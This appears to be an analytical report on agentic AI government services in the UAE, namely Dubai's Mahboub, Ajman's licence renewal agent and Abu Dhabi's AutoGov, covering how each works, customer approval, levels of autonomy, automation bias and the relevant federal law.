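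**Madinati** ("my city") lets residents report a broken pavement, bus shelter or traffic signal by sending a photo through Mahboub on WhatsApp. In its 2024 results, the RTA said Madinati's AI analyses the image, identifies the problem, works out which authority is responsible and writes the description. The WhatsApp version, introduced in 2025, forwards the photo to the relevant RTA department, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA Provides Madinati Service via "Mahboub" Chatbot on WhatsApp*. The RTA's call centre had received 6,525 Madinati reports in the first half of that year, or about 36 a day.

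Madinati arguably gives the AI more to work out than a renewal does, because it has to interpret a photograph, such as one of a cracked kerb, without a form. The AI's part ends once the right department has the report, and employees decide what to repair. Mistakes are also easy to correct, because someone can forward a photo sent to the wrong office, whereas a driver who pays the wrong fine has to get the money back.

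The 2026 version adds coordination between services. Previously, a driver with unpaid fines had to use two services and know which came first. Now the driver states the goal, and the system is supposed to work out which services are needed and run them in order. Emarat Al Youm likewise describes the new ability as coming "in addition to" the information and services that Mahboub already provides. The change is an improvement for people who don't know the RTA's procedures, but a driver with no fines, a valid policy and a recent test may notice almost no difference.

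### Why the counts of services differ

The RTA has published several totals for what Mahboub offers, and their wording helps explain why they rise and fall.

| Period | Total | What the RTA was counting |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 64 | Information services on WhatsApp |
| Spring 2020 | 145 | "Procedural, informational and interactive" transactions |
| August 2025 | 330 | "Diverse services" |
| Full year 2025 | 32 | Interactive services |
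| November 2026 | 5, plus about 100 | Vehicle licensing services completed in full, plus information services |

The drop from 330 services in August 2025 to 32 interactive services in December reflects a different way of counting, not the removal of services. The 330 almost certainly includes topics that Mahboub can explain as well as transactions it can complete. The whole RTA offers only 105 digital services across six channels, so Mahboub can't complete 330 unless it divides them up much more finely. The 32 interactive services are probably those that let the customer take some action, and 15 of them were new or improved in the latest phase of the RTA's service plan.

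The November figures are harder to reconcile with the earlier totals. Five services in full is far below 32, presumably because the figure covers only vehicle licensing and perhaps only the agentic version. The "about 100" information services are also well below the roughly 300 that the earlier totals imply. The new version may cover fewer topics than the old one for now, or the RTA may have grouped its topics differently. The RTA regroups services from time to time. Dubai Media Office's *RTA streamlines and integrates vehicle licensing services* describes the authority merging six export and transfer services into one, so a falling count can mean a simpler system.

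Neither the October announcement nor the November text identifies the fifth vehicle licensing service. The October announcement named four as examples, and the November text gives the total without a list.

### Targets in the RTA's AI strategy

Mattar Al Tayer, the RTA's director general, launched the updated strategy on 1 November 2026. It covers 41 areas of the authority's work and includes 40 AI products planned for its first two phases, over two and a half years. The RTA expects more than AED 300 million a year in added value. It also aims to move half of its operations and services to agentic AI, and in December Al Tayer gave a target date of the end of 2027.

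The RTA wants Mahboub to double the speed at which customers complete services, and wants the share of services delivered through it to reach 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. The 50% target has the same deadline as the authority-wide one but covers a single channel, so the RTA could meet either without the other. For example, an AI tool that plans bus routes would count only towards the authority-wide target.

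The strategy text in Al Bayan gives the percentages without defining a share of services. If it means a share of transactions, the target looks unattainable. The RTA counted 628 million digital transactions in 2025, so 10% would be about 63 million a year, and Mahboub's total by August 2025 was 800,000. The 628 million figure is also uncertain. The RTA called it a 13% rise, but a year earlier it had reported 679.6 million for 2024, so it must have changed its method of counting.

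The target most likely refers to the share of the 105 listed services that the agentic version can complete from start to finish. Ten per cent would be ten or eleven services. The target probably doesn't count every interactive service, because the existing 32 would already put Mahboub at 30%, and the RTA would have set a target that it had passed long before. The agentic version could complete five services at the start of November, so the RTA would have had to double that number in two months and then reach about 52 by the end of 2027.

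Neither measure would show whether the assistants work well, because a service could count as delivered through Mahboub even if most customers abandoned it halfway.

Two other systems in the strategy affect the licensing work behind the chat. The first is an AI auditor that reads licensing documents, looks for anomalies and recommends corrections across seven priority services. Saseendran reports that the RTA wants it to check every document within its scope, up to 21 times faster, whereas staff used to check samples. If vehicle renewal is among the seven, the auditor could still review a renewal that took five minutes in the chat. The second system handles certificates of no objection, about 130,000 of which the RTA issues each year for building work near its roads and other assets. The AI guides applicants and checks their documents in advance, then gives engineering advice to the bodies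 that decide whether to approve the work.

### Dubai AI in the Dubai Now app

Dubai drivers can request vehicle renewal through Dubai AI, the city's own assistant, as well as through Mahboub. On 8 December 2026, Al Bayan's *«دبي الآن» يتيح طلب خدماته الحكومية بالصوت والكتابة عبر «Dubai AI»* reported that Dubai Now users could request services by talking or writing to Dubai AI. Dubai Now has more than 450 services from over 50 public and private bodies. Its team has connected a first group to the assistant, including vehicle renewal, traffic fine enquiries, bills and national identity card renewal.

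Harib Al Ali, who works on the app's products, gave "renew my vehicle's ownership" as an example of what a user can say. The assistant then directs the user to the service, where they can review the details and data and follow the available steps, including payment where the service supports it. Al Ali said the benefit is that users do not have to go through the app's menus to find the right service.

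For renewals, Dubai AI does much less than the RTA promises for Mahboub. It finds and opens the renewal service, but by Al Ali's account the user still has to work through it. A driver with unpaid fines might well have to make a second request. However, Dubai AI covers far more than vehicle services, accepts speech, and appears to be available now, since Al Bayan reports that people can already use it.

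Dubai AI could eventually take requests and pass them to the RTA's specialised assistants to carry out. Part of the connection already exists, because the RTA supplies many of its services through Dubai Now. But neither announcement describes such an arrangement, and for now the two chatbots would probably take a driver through different procedures to renew the same car's registration.

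## Trade licence renewal by an AI agent in Ajman

On 23 July 2026 the Department of Digital Ajman announced that it had completed the UAE's first trade licence renewal by agentic AI. Ajman's Department of Economic Development (DED) issues trade licences, which businesses need to operate. The government contacts the business first in Ajman, whereas a driver has to write to Mahboub to start it.

The announcement reports a single transaction, and doesn't name the business or say how long the renewal took. Al Bayan's headline refers to "services", but the first phase covers only licence renewal. The departments' systems worked together in this one case, which Digital Ajman probably chose with some care. By comparison, Ajman DED's page on ordinary renewals, *Commercial License Renewal Service*, shows a count of 10,247 users.

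Digital Ajman doesn't appear to have since published how many licences the agent has renewed. In October, DED showed the service on Ajman's stand at an AI exhibition in Abu Dhabi. Al Bayan's account of the stand lists the service among other projects and gives no figures for use or time saved.

### From the notice to the new licence

The system automatically notifies the business before its licence expires, and a link in the notice opens an assistant in AjmanOne, the emirate's single app for government services. The announcement doesn't specify how many days before expiry the notice is sent or through which channel, but Fast Company Middle East's *Ajman becomes the first UAE government to deploy agentic AI* describes it as arriving in AjmanOne. If so, an owner who hasn't installed the app might not get it.

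The next step depends on the shop's lease. Ajman Government's *Renew Trade License* lists a valid attested lease, one certified by the Municipality and Planning Department, among the required documents. For three months during the pandemic, DED let businesses renew without a lease, provided that they submitted one within a month of the period's end, according to Khaleej Times' *Combating coronavirus* (2020).

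One department therefore issues the licence, and another certifies the lease it depends on. In the ordinary procedure, an owner whose lease has expired has to notice this, deal with the municipality and then go back to DED. The new service is meant to handle both renewals. If the lease is valid, the licence renewal goes ahead; otherwise, the assistant first guides the owner through renewing the lease and then continues with the licence.

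The official texts say the customer is "guided" through the lease renewal, which may mean the customer still fills in most of the municipality's form.

### A shop with a valid lease and with a lapsed one

Suppose a stationery shop in Ajman pays AED 40,000 a year in rent, and its licence expires at the end of the month. The shop is invented, but the fees are official. The table combines the July announcement with the ordinary rules for licences and leases. Those rules don't mention the assistant, so its screens may differ from the table.

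| What the owner has to do | Type of action | Lease still valid | Lease lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the link and start the renewal | Decide | Yes | Yes |
| Log in with UAE PASS | Prove identity | Yes | Yes |
| Agree a new lease with the landlord | Decide and sign | No | Yes |
| Approve the request to attest the lease | Sign | No | Yes |
| Pay the lease fees | Pay | No | AED 2,600 or more |
| Choose a licence period of one to three years | Decide | Yes | Yes |
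| Pay the licence fees | Pay | AED 3,810 or more | AED 3,810 or more |

An owner with a valid lease has little to do in either the existing online service or the new procedure. In the existing service, the owner logs in, submits an application with the documents attached, pays and receives the licence. The official estimate for this is 10 minutes on DED's page and 15 on the Ajman Government's. The assistant could save the owner a few minutes by removing the need to attach a lease that the municipality already has on file, though the reminder may be more useful.

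If the lease has lapsed, the owner must first get the landlord's agreement, which no government assistant can supply, and then have the new lease attested. Under Ajman Government's *Authentication of Lease Contract for Commercial Purposes*, the applicant submits a form, a copy of the tenant's identity card and, in some areas, a certificate from the sewerage company. The tenant then approves the request with a digital identity. The municipality charges 5% of the annual rent, which is AED 2,000 for this shop. Cleaning fees add at least AED 600 and, for some activities, as much as AED 48,000. Sewerage charges may also apply.

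Attestation officially takes one day, but negotiating the rent could easily take several weeks. DED charges for late renewal once a month has passed since the licence expired, and it counts part of a month as a whole one. A notice sent a week before expiry would therefore be ample for an owner who only needs attestation, but might leave an owner who also has to negotiate the rent facing a penalty.

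According to the Arabic announcement, the service continues the licence renewal after the lease step, so the owner doesn't have to look for the next step. The announcement doesn't explain how this works if the landlord takes ten days. The service might detect the new lease and send another message, or the owner might have to reopen the app and ask.

### Headless design

The Arabic term for these headless services means "services without an interface", though the shop's owner still uses a chat window in AjmanOne, which is just one way to reach the renewal service. Digital Ajman hasn't published a technical description of the system behind the service.

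To check the lease, any authorised program might send a licence number to the municipality's system and receive an answer such as "valid until March" or "expired". Calculating the fee, submitting the application and issuing the licence can be separate operations of the same kind.

The design would help with fees, on which the two official pages disagree. Before the Chamber of Commerce's charges, the fees on the Ajman Government's page total AED 2,810. Those on DED's page total AED 3,100 because two registrations are priced higher, and DED adds AED 3,000 for a limited liability company. An assistant that relied on a web page could quote either total. If every channel used one calculation, the owner would see the same amount everywhere, and the department would have to correct it only once. Digital Ajman gives a similar reason for the design, saying it can launch services faster without rebuilding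 them for each channel.

Letting other software submit renewals directly creates a security risk because it bypasses the "confirm" button, where a web page would normally check that the owner agrees. The service therefore has to require proof of the owner's approval with every request. Otherwise, a faulty assistant could renew a licence for a business that was about to close.

Officials also use "headless" more loosely. At the October exhibition, they described it as a system of smart assistants that complete procedures for the customer, and as a shift from responding to requests to anticipating needs. The first describes agentic AI and the second describes proactive services. Ajman's renewal may well be headless, agentic and proactive, but a headless service could run without any AI and could start only when the customer asks.

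### What the AI adds to a fixed workflow

An ordinary script could do everything described in the July announcement. It would compare today's date with the expiry date, send a link, look up the lease, open the lease form if necessary and return to the licence. The developers knew about the lease step in advance and could have written it as a single branch, although it may look like an agent changing its plan.

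Dubai had a simpler version years earlier. Business owners could renew a licence by texting its number, according to Dubai Media Office's *6464 licences auto renewed in January 2021, says Dubai Economy*. The old procedure had taken four visits and seven steps. CXO Insight Middle East also lists "Automatic Renewal" among the earlier digital services of Ajman's own DED.

In August 2026, Ajman's municipality began cancelling digital leases automatically as soon as both parties agreed, without requiring attachments or an employee's approval. Emarat Al Youm's *بلدية عجمان تطلق خدمة موحدة لإلغاء العقود الرقمية بتصفير بيروقراطي 100%* (2026) describes the service without mentioning an AI agent. Going by the published descriptions, the service automates its task more completely than the agentic licence renewal does.

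AI would be more useful where a case doesn't fit the form. For example, a landlord might have renumbered the building, so that the lease is for unit 4 and the licence for unit 6. An agent could notice that the address and tenant were otherwise the same, ask the owner for an explanation and pass the file to an employee with the discrepancy marked. It could also answer questions in ordinary language, or work out which permits a business needs after adding a new activity.

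Digital Ajman may have built some of this, but the announcement doesn't describe such a case, name the AI model or specify which choices the assistant makes for itself. It is therefore unclear whether the AI plans the renewal or mainly handles the conversation while the steps follow a fixed sequence. A few examples of renewals that went wrong, and how the assistant responded, would answer this better than a count of successful ones.

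### Decisions by the customer and by officials

Al Bayan reports in Arabic that the service handles the complexity in the background while the customer remains the decision-maker at every main step. The English version in Aletihad lacks this sentence, but it fits the order of events elsewhere in the announcement, where the system identifies a need, prepares the procedure, requests approval and only then coordinates with the departments. This is step-by-step approval, whereas AutoGov uses a standing authorisation.

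English-language coverage gave a different impression. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) called the transaction "fully automated", and Fast Company Middle East referred to "autonomous execution", though both also mention approvals. The accounts are compatible if "automated" refers to the government's side of the work, but the announcement doesn't say that no employee took part.

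The announcement also doesn't list the main steps. Payment is surely one, although it is never mentioned, and renewing a lease must be another, since it commits the shop to another term of rent. Choosing between one and three years is less clearly a main step. The assistant could ask the owner, or it could offer the same period as last time and treat approval of the total as approval of the period too.

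The assurance about employees is weaker because it isn't a specific promise about licence renewal. Digital Ajman lists human oversight among the things that successful agentic services depend on, along with governance, good data, secure connections between systems and continuous monitoring.

Digital Ajman completed the first renewal in July, before the emirate had general rules for AI projects, though it may have applied rules of its own. Sheikh Ammar bin Humaid Al Nuaimi, the Crown Prince, presented the renewal as part of the Ajman Artificial Intelligence Programme and spoke of a clear framework for governance and accountability. Two weeks later, Al Bayan reported that the programme was starting its executive phase. It had formed a governance committee but had not yet prepared the common framework that would set risk levels, approved AI models and the procedure for authorising projects.

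### Licences that need further approvals

The official renewal pages list no inspection or employee check for an ordinary shop, and the estimated time of 10 to 15 minutes leaves little room for either. Any official review is more likely to happen when the lease is authenticated. Ajman Government's *Authentication of Lease Contract for Residential Purposes* lists waiting for approval from administrative staff as a step for home leases. The page for commercial leases has no such step, but it allows one day for processing and lists a fee of AED 500 to 1,000 for initial approvals and for health and environmental activities.

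Some businesses need external approvals as well as a valid lease. Both renewal pages provide for these approvals, and DED's page links them to high-risk activities and the authorities that regulate them. The pages don't list those activities, but other official documents give some examples.

Environmental companies need separate municipal approval when they start and when they renew. Ajman Government's *Request for Approval of Environmental Services Company* requires a profile of the company's capabilities and allows two working days for approval, which suggests that a person reads the profile. The fee is AED 500 for service companies and AED 1,000 for those that do environmental studies.

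Licensing private clinics and pharmacies involves the federal Ministry of Health and Prevention (MoHAP). MoHAP (2019) announced an agreement with DED to improve the electronic link between them so that these businesses could renew through DED. The ministry still has a role in licensing, even if the owner uses only one website.

Fire safety rules may affect far more shops. The UAE Cabinet's *Schedule No. (1) Attached to Cabinet Resolution No. (24) of 2012* (2012) sets fees for Civil Defence certificates of compliance, including for ordinary businesses such as flour sellers (AED 200) and fish traders (AED 300). Ajman's renewal pages don't mention the certificate. It could be one of the external approvals, or Civil Defence could enforce it separately.

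Some licences and permits also have to be renewed in a particular order. A branch can't renew its licence until the main business has done so. A company with a warehouse needs a separate permit for it, which costs AED 300, and Ajman DED's *Warehouse Permit Renewal Service* requires the trade licence to be valid first.

An agent could be very useful here by working out the order of the approvals, requesting each one and tracking the replies. But the July announcement mentions only the lease, so the first phase probably suits shops like the stationer's best. A clinic owner might get the same reminder and then find that the assistant can't complete the renewal.

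### Ajman's AI programme and later services

Ajman launched its AI programme in May 2026, two months before the licence renewal. Sharjah24 (2026) reported a goal of 100 AI initiatives under the leadership of Sheikh Humaid bin Ammar Al Nuaimi, with a promise that people would "always come first". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* describes the programme as a three-year effort covering new technology, training and common standards.

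The municipality, which handles the lease half of the renewal, set itself a much shorter deadline. In May its chairman ordered 25 AI initiatives by September, according to Zawya's *Ajman Municipality to roll out 25 AI initiatives by September 2026*. By the end of September the number had grown to 27, and he was telling staff to keep working until all were complete, according to Al Bayan's *راشد بن حميد يثمّن تنفيذ 27 مبادرة للذكاء الاصطناعي في بلدية عجمان* (2026). Many are tools for employees, such as software that checks invoices or predicts which premises inspectors should visit first. One planning project is meant to cut approval times from 21 days to three.

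Ajman's Chamber of Commerce gave the first speed figures for an agentic service in the emirate. In October it launched an agent for certificates of origin, which exporters use to show where their goods were made. Emarat Al Youm reported that the agent completes an application in under three minutes, with four clicks from the customer. The Chamber didn't say how long applications took before or how many certificates had been issued. The figures also don't show how long a licence renewal takes, because a renewal may have to wait for a landlord.

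On 7 December the Crown Prince launched Amna, an assistant that submits service requests on customers' behalf. Al Bayan reported that it would appear in AjmanOne's chat section within days, starting with 14 municipal services, and that customers would soon be able to speak to it by calling the government's contact centre. The report doesn't list the services or say whether Amna replaces the assistant from July. Commercial lease renewal would be an obvious choice, since the municipality had already shown it at the October exhibition. If Amna can renew a lease both by telephone and in the app using the same underlying service, that will be the first practical evidence that the headless design works across channels.

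## What runs without a request and what needs approval

Ajman's system contacts a business before its licence expires, while a driver has to message Mahboub first. AutoGov needs no message from either side once a resident has switched it on. WAM's headline described all three services as "proactive" and "autonomous", which obscures most of these differences.

| | TAMM AutoGov | Mahboub, agentic version | Ajman licence renewal |
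|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A due date, after the customer has switched the feature on | A message from the customer | An approaching expiry date, which triggers a notice |
| What the AI does | Checks eligibility, coordinates with the bodies involved, then renews, pays or books | Runs linked steps in order, such as fines and then registration | Checks the lease, guides its renewal if necessary, prepares the licence renewal |
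| What the customer approves | Preferences and consent, once in advance | The request, the login and the payment; any other confirmations are unclear | Every "main step", without a published list of them |
| What an official reviews | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; "human oversight where required" |
| How the customer authorises payment | In advance; the method and any limit are unclear | In the conversation, through Dubai Sadad | Unclear; probably by approving the fee |
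| Whether the public can use it now | Live since October 2025, according to the DGE, but unconfirmed for each task | Unconfirmed; the older version is public | One completed renewal in July 2026; wider access unconfirmed |

Because of the last row, this is mostly a comparison of designs. In a one-sentence summary on its *Press Releases* page, the RTA says it "has upgraded Mahboub", but it could have finished the upgrade without yet opening the new version to customers.

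The row on official review has the least information. All three governments describe what customers will experience in much more detail than what their employees will do.

### If the customer does nothing

Suppose three people go abroad for six weeks and ignore their phones: an Abu Dhabi driver who has authorised AutoGov to renew a car registration, a shop owner in Ajman, and a driver in Dubai. Each has a renewal due in the first few days.

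If AutoGov works as officials describe it, the Abu Dhabi driver comes home to a renewed registration. The shop owner comes home to an unanswered notice, an expired licence and probably a late charge. The Dubai driver's registration has also expired, because the driver never messaged Mahboub.

Only AutoGov would complete a recurring service without a new request. It still depends on the permission the driver gave earlier, and a resident who never switched it on would be no better off than the driver in Dubai, apart from any reminders in the app. Some press coverage leaves out the need for permission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*, writes that TAMM pays a user's parking fine, "sometimes before you ask". A payment made before the user asks may still have the user's permission, and a fine isn't a recurring service.

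AutoGov could renew something the customer no longer wants, such as the registration of a car about to be scrapped, while Mahboub and the Ajman service are more likely to leave a task undone. A late renewal usually brings a known penalty, but an unwanted one may be hard to reverse, so a good way to cancel matters more for AutoGov.

How much the customer has to do varies even within TAMM. Shory, a digital insurance platform, offers vehicle insurance renewal through TAMM. Fintech News Middle East reports that residents can renew the policy, arrange an inspection and complete the registration in a single process. With a feature called "Single Prompt", the customer gives one command in ordinary language, and the system validates and executes it. AutoGov uses verified data stored for the next renewal, so the customer doesn't have to give a command.

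The Shory service shows that TAMM can connect a car's registration to an insurer. AutoGov would need this connection to renew a car's registration automatically, but the service doesn't show how AutoGov would choose the insurance policy.

It is also unclear when customers must verify their identity. Fintech News Middle East describes the Shory transactions as authenticated through UAE PASS, while Lacsina writes in *Abu Dhabi unveils world’s first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025* that AutoGov can act without users logging in. Most likely, UAE PASS identifies the customer at the start and the standing authorisation covers later renewals. If customers had to approve every renewal in UAE PASS, AutoGov would be closer to a reminder with a very short form than to an automatic service.

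### The no-stop shop

Digital government researchers called the ideal behind AutoGov a **no-stop shop** well before its launch. In a no-stop shop, citizens receive a service without having to do anything. *From one-stop shop to no-stop shop* (Scholta, Mertens, Kowalkiewicz and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a one-stop shop, a single place where people can get many government services but still have to work out which one they need, ask for it and fill in a form.

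Their model covers how far a government has joined up its data collection and storage, and what it uses the data for. A government that stores licence and lease records together can avoid asking for the lease again. To go further, it has to use those records to anticipate needs as well as answer requests.

Mahboub is closest to a one-stop shop. Drivers may no longer need to know that fines must be settled before registration, but they still need to know that the registration is due. Ajman's service goes further because the government identifies the need for renewal and contacts the owner. It falls short of a no-stop shop because the owner still has to open the link, approve the main steps and presumably pay.

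AutoGov also falls short on a strict reading because the customer has to set it up, but that seems a little harsh for a service that may run for ten years on preferences set in one afternoon. Counting what the customer does for each renewal is more informative. With AutoGov, the customer sets up the service the first time and does nothing after that, at least while the stored details remain correct.

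The last stage of a staged model, in which a service runs without a request, is best for only some services. Since 2015, Austria has used birth records to pay family allowance to many new parents without an application, and few parents would object to receiving money they are entitled to. A licence renewal takes money from the customer and may commit a shop to another year or more of business, so it is reasonable for Ajman to ask for approval first. If Ajman renewed every licence automatically, the service would be closer to the no-stop ideal but worse for an owner who was planning to close.

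### The user's role, from operator to observer

The no-stop model is about how much the citizen has to do to get a service. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels, each named after the user's role while an agent is working. In the last column, this report applies those definitions to the UAE services.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Closest case |
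|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | An ordinary online form with a chatbot beside it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Ajman, if the lease has lapsed |
| 3 | Consultant | Supplies preferences or knowledge while the agent leads | TAMM's AI Assistant, when the owner picks an insurer |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs permission | Ajman, if the lease is valid; probably Mahboub |
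| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent | AutoGov, after the set-up |

Ajman's renewal fits level 4 when the lease is valid, because the system prepares the procedure and the owner agrees to it. When the lease has lapsed, the renewal fits level 2 better, because the owner has to do much more than approve it. They must negotiate with a landlord and sign a contract, while the assistant guides the rest of the process.

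It is less clear which of Mahboub's steps need the driver's approval. The driver sets the goal, and the specialised assistants are supposed to work out the steps. Login and payment are natural points to ask for permission, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether the driver confirms each fine, the total or the whole sequence at once. Emirates 24|7 calls the service "step-by-step", which could describe either the customer's experience or the order in which the software works.

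AutoGov belongs at level 5 because the resident has no part in a normal renewal. But an observer in this framework can follow what the agent is doing and switch it off, and the DGE's launch release doesn't describe a record of actions or an off switch. Mohamed Al Askar, TAMM's director general, told Ghaith that government becomes "an invisible enabler", which would make it hard for residents to observe. A customer who gets only a receipt after each payment couldn't follow the agent's actions as they happened.

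Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice separate from an agent's capability, so a high autonomy level doesn't imply clever software. A bank's direct debit does no planning, but it would be at level 5 with AutoGov if the user's role were the only test. Abu Dhabi could lower AutoGov to level 4 by adding a confirmation before each payment, without changing the AI.

Mahboub and Ajman's service compare differently under the two frameworks. In the no-stop model, Ajman's service is ahead because the government makes the first contact. By the user's role, the two services are probably level, since in both the customer approves what the software has prepared. The difference arises because starting a service is separate from controlling it. WAM uses "proactive" for the former and "autonomous" for the latter, and only AutoGov can reasonably be called both.

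Neither framework accounts well for review by officials. If an employee in Abu Dhabi checked every automatic renewal by hand, the resident would still have nothing to do, and AutoGov's position in both frameworks would stay the same.

### What the customer can see before agreeing

Approval is most useful when the customer knows something the government doesn't. A shop owner may know the business is about to close, or a driver may know someone else was using the car on the day of a fine. Software can't find either fact in a licensing record, so asking the customer first could prevent a mistake.

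Customers are much less able to check whether the software has applied the rules correctly. In Ajman, two official pages give ordinary renewal fee totals that differ by AED 290. An owner who saw either total on an approval screen would have little reason to doubt it, so approving the payment would show that the owner was willing to pay but not that the fee was correct.

A useful approval screen for a licence renewal would show this year's fee beside last year's, state the length of the new licence, point out any other changes and explain what happens if the owner declines. Ajman's announcement doesn't describe the screen, although the promise in Al Bayan that the customer decides at every main step depends heavily on it.

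With Mahboub, the RTA wants to reduce the number of steps and the switching between pages and channels. Most drivers will welcome this, but it may also make fines harder to check. A separate page for fines might list each violation with its date and place, while a chat might show only "two fines, AED 800". A driver who would have noticed an unfamiliar street on the list could easily pay the total. The RTA can avoid this by putting the details in the chat, though this makes the message longer.

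AutoGov's customers give their approval in advance. A resident who authorises utility payments in January is approving a rule, "pay this bill whenever it arrives", before the August bill exists, so any check on the amount has to come from the settings or from a later notice. Apolitical notes that accuracy, consent and oversight matter more when a system acts without being asked.

### Evidence on routine approval

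Even a good approval screen doesn't help a customer who taps "approve" without reading it. Programmers who work with AI agents have had this problem on a large scale, because the agents can ask for permission many times an hour. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Someone who approves almost every request might stop reading them, but the figure doesn't prove that users do, since most of the requests may be sensible.

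A better test is what people do when the agent is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 participants an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The study varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

The agent did well when the plan was good and people were involved in the execution where needed. But participants also tended to trust plausible plans that were wrong. This finding is the most relevant one for Ajman and Dubai, whose services also prepare a sequence of steps for an ordinary person to accept. A renewal with a small error, such as the wrong licence period, will usually look plausible. The main difference is that the participants used simulated money, and people may read more carefully when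 the money is their own.

People also move away from approving each step when they have the choice. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent. New users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have approved less in advance and instead stepped in when something looked wrong.

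That result is encouraging for programmers, who are often at the screen while the agent works, but AutoGov's users are meant to be doing something else. If they gave up approvals in the same way, they would have no chance to interrupt unless the app told them what was about to happen.

The comparison with coding may also exaggerate the problem. Someone who renews a trade licence once a year sees the approval request too rarely to get bored of it, and a fee of several thousand dirhams attracts attention. But people in the UAE already approve UAE PASS notifications on their phones to log in to many services, and they could approve a payment request just as quickly if it looked like another login.

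Trust in government probably also makes residents more willing to switch AutoGov on. When asked about trust in AutoGov, Ruba Al Hassan of the DGE pointed to the government's record of keeping its promises. Rashid cites Edelman's 2026 survey, in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries. The same trust may make residents less inclined to check what AutoGov does, though the survey didn't test that.

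Employees who review an AI's work can make the same mistake as customers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors trained to use AI. Each worked through written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%.

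The trial is a reason not to assume that an official review will catch all the software's mistakes, although diagnosis is harder than checking a lease and a licensing officer may have a clear rule to apply. "Human oversight where required" would be more reassuring if Ajman published how often its reviewers disagreed with the system.

These studies support asking for approval less often and choosing better moments to ask. With a spending limit on utility payments, AutoGov might ask a household about only one unusual bill a year, and the household is more likely to check one request properly than twelve. A limit wouldn't catch every problem, though. If the household had moved out in July and forgotten to cancel, AutoGov would keep paying any bill of the usual size.

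## Consent, personal data and responsibility for errors

A household that had kept paying the bills on a flat after moving out would find no rule on refunds in the two federal decree-laws most likely to cover them, both from September 2021. The decree-law on electronic transactions gives legal force to transactions that software carries out, and the one on personal data exempts government bodies. Residents therefore depend mainly on their emirate's own rules and on the terms they accept in the app.

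### Automated transactions

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (46) of 2021 On Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* (2021) took effect in January 2022. Its definition of government entities includes local ones, so it should apply to the DGE, the RTA and Ajman's departments, though the Cabinet can exclude any entity. It defines an "automated electronic agent" as a system that operates wholly or partly by itself, without a person intervening at the time. Both a bank's standing order and an AI model would meet that definition, so a court wouldn't have to decide how sophisticated AutoGov is before applying the law to it.

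Under Article 11, two automated systems can make a valid contract even if no person is directly involved. A person can also make a contract with an automated system if they know, or should know, that it will act automatically. If AutoGov bought a car insurance policy from an insurer's system, the policy would probably be binding.

A licence is harder to fit into these rules because it is a government decision rather than a contract. Article 28 lets government bodies issue licences and decisions as electronic records and collect fees electronically, with the same legal effect as on paper. That makes an electronic licence valid, but it doesn't settle whether software may decide to renew it.

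Article 12 matters most when something goes wrong. A message counts as the sender's own if it came from an agent that the sender, or someone acting for the sender, programmed to operate automatically. The recipient may then assume that the message is what the sender meant, unless the recipient knows, or should know, that a technical fault in transmission caused an error. That exception would be little help to a resident whose agent misunderstood a rule and sent a clear instruction to pay.

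The article works well for a shop whose software orders stock from a supplier. With AutoGov, the government built the agent, a government body often receives the application, and the resident has supplied only some preferences. A court might treat the application as the resident's, because AutoGov sent it on the resident's behalf. It might also hold the DGE responsible for the agent's mistakes, because the DGE designed it. The law has no special rule for cases where the recipient's side supplies the agent.

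### What a digital signature proves

The law has several grades of electronic signature, and only the highest, a "qualified" signature, is equal to a handwritten one. It needs a certificate from a licensed provider and a signing device that neither alters the data nor hides it from the signer. The grade below, an "advanced" signature, must be under the signer's sole control and linked to the signed data so that any later change can be detected. The Cabinet set out the technical details in executive regulations issued in March 2023 and in force from the end of June, according to Taylor Wessing's *Electronic Transactions and Trust Services in the UAE* (2023).

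A signature applies only to the data signed, so a signed standing authorisation is good evidence that the resident accepted the settings shown that day, but not that they accepted the amount of any later bill. To defend a disputed payment, the DGE would need to produce those settings and show that the payment fell within them.

The law also divides responsibility for misuse of a digital identity. The holder is responsible for the consequences of being careless with it, not reporting a security problem immediately or supplying inaccurate data. A department that relies on the identity is responsible if it fails to check that it is valid. Licensed providers of signatures and similar services are liable for damage they cause by breaching their duties. These rules would help if someone stole a phone or forged a signature, but they don't cover an agent that identifies the right person and then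 pays the wrong amount.

### The exemption for government bodies

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) looks more promising because Article 18 gives people the right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, especially those that have legal effects or harm them. If the person asks, whoever controls the data must also involve a human in reviewing the decision. Article 13 lets people find out which decisions about them are based on automated processing.

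These rules don't bind the departments behind the three services, because Article 2 excludes "Government Data" and "Governmental entities which control or process Personal Data". The law doesn't define a governmental entity, but nothing in the exemption limits it to federal bodies. A driver who wanted a person to review an automatic renewal therefore couldn't rely on Article 18 against the DGE or the RTA.

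Even without the exemption, the right to object might be of little use to AutoGov's users, because it doesn't apply to people who gave valid consent to the automated processing in advance. A standing authorisation could count as such consent. The duty to provide a human reviewer might still apply, because the article doesn't clearly limit it to decisions that are open to objection. Users would also benefit from the conditions for valid consent. Consent must be specific and clear, the controller must be able to prove it, and the person must be able to withdraw it easily at any time. The DGE could voluntarily adopt all of these conditions for AutoGov, starting with an obvious "off" switch.

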